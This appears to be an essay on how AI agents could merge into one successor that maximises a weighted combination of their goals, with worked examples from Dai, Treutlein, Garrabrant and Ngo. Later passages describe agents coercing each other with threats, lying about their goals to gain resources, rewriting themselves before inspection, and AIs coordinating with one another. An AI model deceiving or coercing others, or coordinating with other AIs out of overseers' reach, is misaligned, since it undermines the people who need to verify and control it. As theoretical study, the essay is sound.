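Each agent should accept the merger only if, judged by its own original goal, it expects to do at least as well as it would by refusing. Suppose that without a merger A and B would fight, and each would have an even chance of taking all the machines intact. Each therefore expects a score of 0.5 if it refuses. With B's scores back at a tenth of a point per copy, the weights have these effects.

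| A's weight | What the merged agent does | A expects | B expects | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | Gives everything to B | 0 | 1 | No, A refuses |
| Exactly 2/7 | Is indifferent, and keeps A with some probability p | p | 1 − 0.4·p | Only if p is at least ½ |
| Between 2/7 and 1 | Keeps A on 40 units | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Exactly 1 | Keeps A, but has no reason to run copies of B | 1 | 0 to 0.6 | Only if B can count on at least 0.5 |

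When A has all the weight, the merged agent might give A 100 units even though 60 of them are useless to it. That is not Pareto optimal, because another division would be better for B and no worse for A. Maximising in rounds avoids this waste. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that a result is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises a finite sequence of weighted sums, where each round chooses among the options that survived the previous round. No weight may be negative, and in the last round every weight must be positive. In this example, the first round could count only A's score and the second could count both, which leaves A with 40 units and B with six copies. The theorem assumes that the achievable combinations of scores form a closed, convex set. Lotteries over a finite list of outcomes satisfy this, and for them one round with positive weights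 can reach every Pareto-optimal result.

Equal weights on a common scale won't always satisfy both agents. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes this objection to choosing a compromise by normalising utility functions. The paper is about agents too far apart to interact, who might still cooperate because each one's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on either goal. Each unit spent on Alice's goal adds 1 to her utility, while x units spent on Bob's goal in one place add √(2x) to his. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

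If both instead maximise the unweighted sum of the two utilities, each spends half a unit on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's. Alice gets 14, but Bob gets only 2, so he should refuse. If they count Bob's utility double, each spends 2 units on Bob's goal, and Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. Both do better by accepting than by refusing as long as Bob's weight is between about 1.58 and 2.24 times Alice's.

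Treutlein favours choosing within that range by using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. In this example, Bob's weight is then about 1.9 times Alice's, and they get about 11.3 and 3.8. The weights come from what the parties would get without a deal, rather than from a rule about scales.

Treutlein also proves that, when the achievable sets have smooth boundaries, the agents must all use the same weights to reach a Pareto-optimal result. This matters for a merger in which A and B both keep running with rewritten goals. Suppose Alice weights the two utilities equally, while Bob weights his own three times as much as hers. Alice spends half a unit on Bob's goal and Bob spends 4.5 units on it, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. If both had weighted Bob's utility twice as much as Alice's, Bob would still have got 4, and Alice would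 have got 11.

How well an agent expects to do by refusing may depend on threats. Treutlein distinguishes a fallback in which all agents pursue their own goals from one in which they choose actions to strengthen their bargaining position. Bargaining from threats can leave an agent worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. If B can convincingly threaten to wreck the machines unless A agrees, A may expect only 0.1 from refusing and accept a merger that keeps it running with probability 0.2. Both agents then meet the acceptance condition, but the deal isn't necessarily fair.

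With three or more agents, comparing the merger with no deal isn't enough, because two of them might do better by merging without the third. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution can be unstable in this way. If each agent's utility is a sum of what the agents separately contribute, whether a stable compromise exists depends on how a group that leaves expects the rest to respond. One always exists if the group expects the rest to choose the plan that helps it least, among those that are Pareto optimal for the rest. One may not exist if the group expects the others to go back to their own goals.

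### A checklist for the merged goal

Before A and B hand anything over, they can test the merged goal in five ways.

1. Swap the labels. Score every division again with B marked as the holder of A's goal, and then with the merged agent marked. The scores should stay the same. If the agents had kept the words "I" and "my", the merged agent could delete them both, keep 40 units for itself and run six copies of itself on the rest. It would score this plan (1, 0.6), the same as the division A and B wanted.

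2. Add a duplicate. Suppose a second process runs A's program on another 40 units, which leaves room for two copies of B. If A's goal points to one process, A still scores 1. If the goal adds up the scores of every process that runs the program, A scores 2. With equal weights the merged score rises from 0.8 to 1.1, so the merged agent makes the duplicate and B falls to 0.2. An extra copy of B should add 0.1 to B's score and nothing to B's weight.

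3. Refine the outcomes. Divide each outcome into more detailed cases, and see whether the agents would still score them alike. "A keeps 40 units" could mean for a day or for good. If A's function doesn't distinguish the two, the merged agent can give A its units on the first day and run ten copies of B from the second. If B's score counts the copies running at the end, this plan gets the top score on both goals, although A has stopped.

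4. Look for gaps. Improve one option slightly and see whether the preference changes as it would after a tie. Suppose B could reach ten copies only by restarting them all without their memories, and it can't rank ten blank copies against six that remember. One of its utility functions gives the six 0.6 and the ten 1, while another gives the six 1 and the ten 0.8. With equal weights the merged agent keeps A under both functions, so the gap is harmless. If A's weight is only 0.2, the two functions lead to different choices.

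5. Compare with refusing. Predict what the merged agent will do, and let each agent score the result by its original goal. The version that counted one point per copy fails, because A gets 0 from the merger and 0.5 from refusing. A high score on the restated goal isn't enough, because the merged agent might earn it by a trick such as moving A's serial number to another program.

The comparison with refusing should come last, since the other tests may change the scores it relies on.

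### When each agent needs everything

A needed only 40 units, so there was room for both agents. Suppose instead that each needs all 100. A's process can't run on less, and B values ten copies at 1 but any smaller number at 0. The scores are (1, 0) if A gets everything, (0, 1) if B does, and (0, 0) if they split the units. A fair coin toss for all the units gives each agent an expected score of 0.5.

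The merged agent scores A's victory at w, B's at 1 − w and the toss at ½. If the weights are equal, all three tie. Otherwise, one of the sure victories beats the toss. No weights make the toss strictly best, because a lottery's expected score is an average of its outcomes' scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Yet the toss may be the only one of the three that both agents would accept. If a fight would destroy the machines one time in five, each agent expects 0.4 from refusing, so each would accept a toss worth 0.5 but not certain defeat.

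Dai described this problem in September 2008. In his example, one AI scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another scores 1 if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. They can't both succeed, but both can fail, either through a destructive war or because each converts half the universe. An AI that maximised the sum of the two scores would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however small the difference. If the original AIs knew the probabilities, the one whose goal was less likely to succeed would refuse to merge.

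Suppose paperclips would succeed with probability 0.90 and staples with probability 0.88. With equal weights, the merged AI scores the paperclip plan at 0.45 and a fair toss between the two plans at 0.445. It chooses the paperclip plan because that score is slightly higher, which leaves the staple AI with 0 instead of the 0.44 it would get from a toss. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI and yet agree to merge into one that standard decision theory would call irrational. He thought the staple AI should insist on a chance close to 50 per cent. That is reasonable if the two are about equally strong, but an AI that expected only a 30 per cent chance from war would gain from a merger that offered it a 35 per cent chance.

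The same difficulty can arise when only one agent has an all-or-nothing goal. In the first merger, suppose B is better defended and expects 0.7 from refusing, while A still expects 0.5. Keeping A leaves B with 0.6, and giving everything to B leaves A with 0, so one agent would refuse either way. A lottery that keeps A with a probability between 0.5 and 0.75 would satisfy both.

### Tossing the coin before building the agent

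A and B can get the benefit of the toss by flipping a coin they both trust before they build the merged agent, and then building one that maximises the winner's function. Each expects 0.5, and the new agent is an ordinary utility maximiser that never has to prefer a lottery. More generally, the agents can bargain over a probability distribution on the weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build an agent that uses them.

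Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, include this kind of randomisation in their model of a machine that serves two parties. The machine can pick a policy at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and then follow it throughout. This makes the set of achievable expected scores convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. The toss therefore doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem. It maximises the equally weighted sum, but so does giving everything to either side, so maximising the sum is no reason to choose the toss. Critch and Russell also state the converse, that any policy maximising a weighted sum is Pareto optimal, even if one weight is zero. Che and colleagues' work shows that this is too strong, since giving A 60 useless units maximised the sum when B's weight was zero.

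Critch and Russell's approach also helps with Dai's locked safe, which an AI with averaged beliefs would leave shut. They score each policy by each party's own beliefs, so if both AIs can use the contents and each pays for its own guess, the merged AI would try both combinations.

If A and B toss a coin first, the loser has a reason to back out before handing over its machines. They can prevent this by transferring everything before the toss to a temporary program that both have checked. If only one agent hands over its machines, the program acts as that agent would have acted alone, so neither agent risks anything by transferring first. If both hand over their machines, the program tosses the coin and builds the winner's agent.

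A tie-breaking rule can make the toss better for both agents. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that another 100 units will turn up later. An agent that maximises only the winner's function has no use for them and no reason to give them to the loser. If it breaks ties by the loser's function, it will satisfy both goals when the extra units appear, so each agent expects ½ + ½·0.1 = 0.55 instead of 0.5. Che and colleagues' theorem rigorously justifies this rule, provided the last round puts positive weight on both goals.

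If every lottery between the two victories ties, another weighted sum can't single out the toss, because it either favours one of the victories or leaves them all tied. The product of the agents' expected scores does favour the toss. If A wins with probability p, the product is p·(1 − p), which is highest at ½. But used as a tie-breaker, the product only matters when options tie exactly. With success rates of 0.90 and 0.88, the options don't tie under equal weights, so the merged AI would still make only paperclips. To choose the toss in that case, it would have to rank its options by the product from the start.

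### Giving up the independence axiom

An agent that ranks lotteries by such a product violates the independence axiom. In the contest for all 100 units, either agent's victory gives a product of 0, so the two victories tie. Mixing each with an even chance of B's victory produces a fair toss, with a product of 0.25, and a certain victory for B, with a product of 0. Independence requires these mixtures to tie as well, because they come from mixing the same lottery into two tied options.

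The researcher Scott Garrabrant accepts this consequence and rejects the axiom. In his example, a married couple must choose where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob more strongly prefers Boston, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They plan to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. The chance of California changes their ranking of the other two cities because Bob already does well in most possible futures.

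An obvious objection is that a trader could exploit Alice and Bob by waiting until they learn that Bob hasn't got the job, then offering them Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would turn the offer down because they judge it as part of the whole plan, as updateless decision theory recommends, and Atlanta is Alice's share of that plan.

A merged agent would likewise have to carry out the plan it chose before the first toss. Suppose it tosses the coin and A wins. Giving A everything now has a product of 0, while tossing again has a product of 0.25. If the agent ranked its options afresh after each result, it would keep tossing and never hand over the machines.

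The merged agent that gave a bonus to even splits could choose a lottery that both agents liked less. Ranking by the product of expected scores avoids this, because if both scores are above 0, raising one without lowering the other always raises the product. Garrabrant's approach therefore keeps unanimity, at least when the agent judges whole plans. But for a contest that A and B can foresee, they can get the same expected scores by tossing a coin first and then building a standard agent, which doesn't have to keep honouring a plan after it learns the result.

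### Can the merged agent value fairness?

Richard Ngo sees a more fundamental problem with weighted averages. He imagines two agents who want cake and value each slice as much as the last. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted average of their goals will either give one of them all the cake or be indifferent about who gets it, in which case the tiniest incentive can decide the whole allocation. The agents might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted average can't include a value that neither of the original goals contains. Ngo considers this especially risky when the agents can't foresee every choice the merged agent will face.

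The usual reply is based on Pareto optimality. If another merger would give both agents higher expected scores, they should choose it. Once no such improvement remains, the result maximises some weighted sum of their expected scores. Where the set of best achievable results is curved, suitable weights select a compromise, as they did for Treutlein's Alice and Bob. Where it is flat, the agents can choose among the weights by coin toss.

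Both agents can also benefit if the merged agent doesn't care which of them gets the cake. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, the resources can make 100 slices for the first agent or 80 for the second, and in the other the numbers are reversed. If the merged agent always divides the resources equally, each agent expects ½·50 + ½·40 = 45 slices. If it weights the agents equally and gives all the resources to whichever one would get more slices, each expects ½·100 = 50. An agent that values every slice equally should prefer this to equal division, although it gets nothing half the time.

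Ngo grants these points but answers that they assume idealised bargaining. If one agent controls everything and promises to take the other's goal into account, the other has little reason to trust it. Agents may prefer to each keep some power, even if their separate decisions sometimes conflict and waste resources. He suggests that they bargain over procedures that give nobody a reason to lie or cheat, such as letting one agent cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

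The Pareto reply is convincing for the merger Dai first proposed, in which both agents inspect the successor and then give it everything they own. An agent that loses out can't go back on the deal because it has already handed over its machines. Ngo's objection is stronger when A and B keep running and only promise to follow a shared goal, or when they can't verify what the successor will do. In those cases neither agent can enforce the better sum, so both may prefer a less efficient procedure that each can enforce.

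### Agents without an explicit utility function

A trained neural network may have no utility function that anyone can write down, or one too entangled with the rest of the network to separate. In his first message about mergers, Dai allowed for a similar case, an intelligence with some goals that don't involve optimising anything, such as answering philosophical questions. He suggested that once it had achieved those goals, its work on the rest could be treated as optimisation. It could then merge, but that wouldn't help if it needed a partner sooner.

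In later discussions, Dai has argued that such agents could still negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. He expects this to be much easier for AIs than for humans, whose nearest equivalent may be raising children together. If each network has a part that scores outcomes, the builders could also connect the two parts and have the successor maximise a weighted average of their outputs, without writing the goals as formulas. They would probably still have to look inside the networks to set the weights.

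If A and B have no formulas, they can run the checklist by experiment. They can put a trial version of the successor in simulated situations, add duplicates, change which process it runs as, and let each agent judge the results. If the trial successor keeps A running in 900 of 1,000 realistic cases, A can estimate its expected score at 0.9 and compare that with the 0.5 it expects from refusing. The estimate may be wrong if the simulations are inaccurate or if the successor behaves differently when it controls real machines.

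Agents that have to ask each other about their goals also have more opportunity to lie. In the first merger, B could claim that it values only a full set of ten copies. Keeping A would then score w and giving everything to B would score 1 − w, so A would need more than half the weight instead of more than 2/7. If A's weight were 0.4, B would get all 100 units by lying. Ngo points out that an agent could even rewrite itself to make such a claim true before anyone inspected it. Dai proposes working out each agent's real goal from records of how it was trained. Ngo doubts this would be reliable, because a sincere change of goal can look much like a disguised one.

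Pressure to merge may also change what agents want. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is likely to be important to an AI's competitiveness. An agent with a complicated goal would then have a reason to replace it with a simple one that others can easily check and add to their own. Dai worries that agents, including humans, might do this before they understand what they value. Suppose A originally cared about both staying online and its work with people, and adopted the 40-unit goal only to make the merger easier. The merged agent might keep A's process running but cut it off from everyone it worked with. This outcome would score 1 on A's new goal. If it would have scored only 0.3 on the old goal, and A could have expected 0.5 on that goal by refusing, A should have refused.
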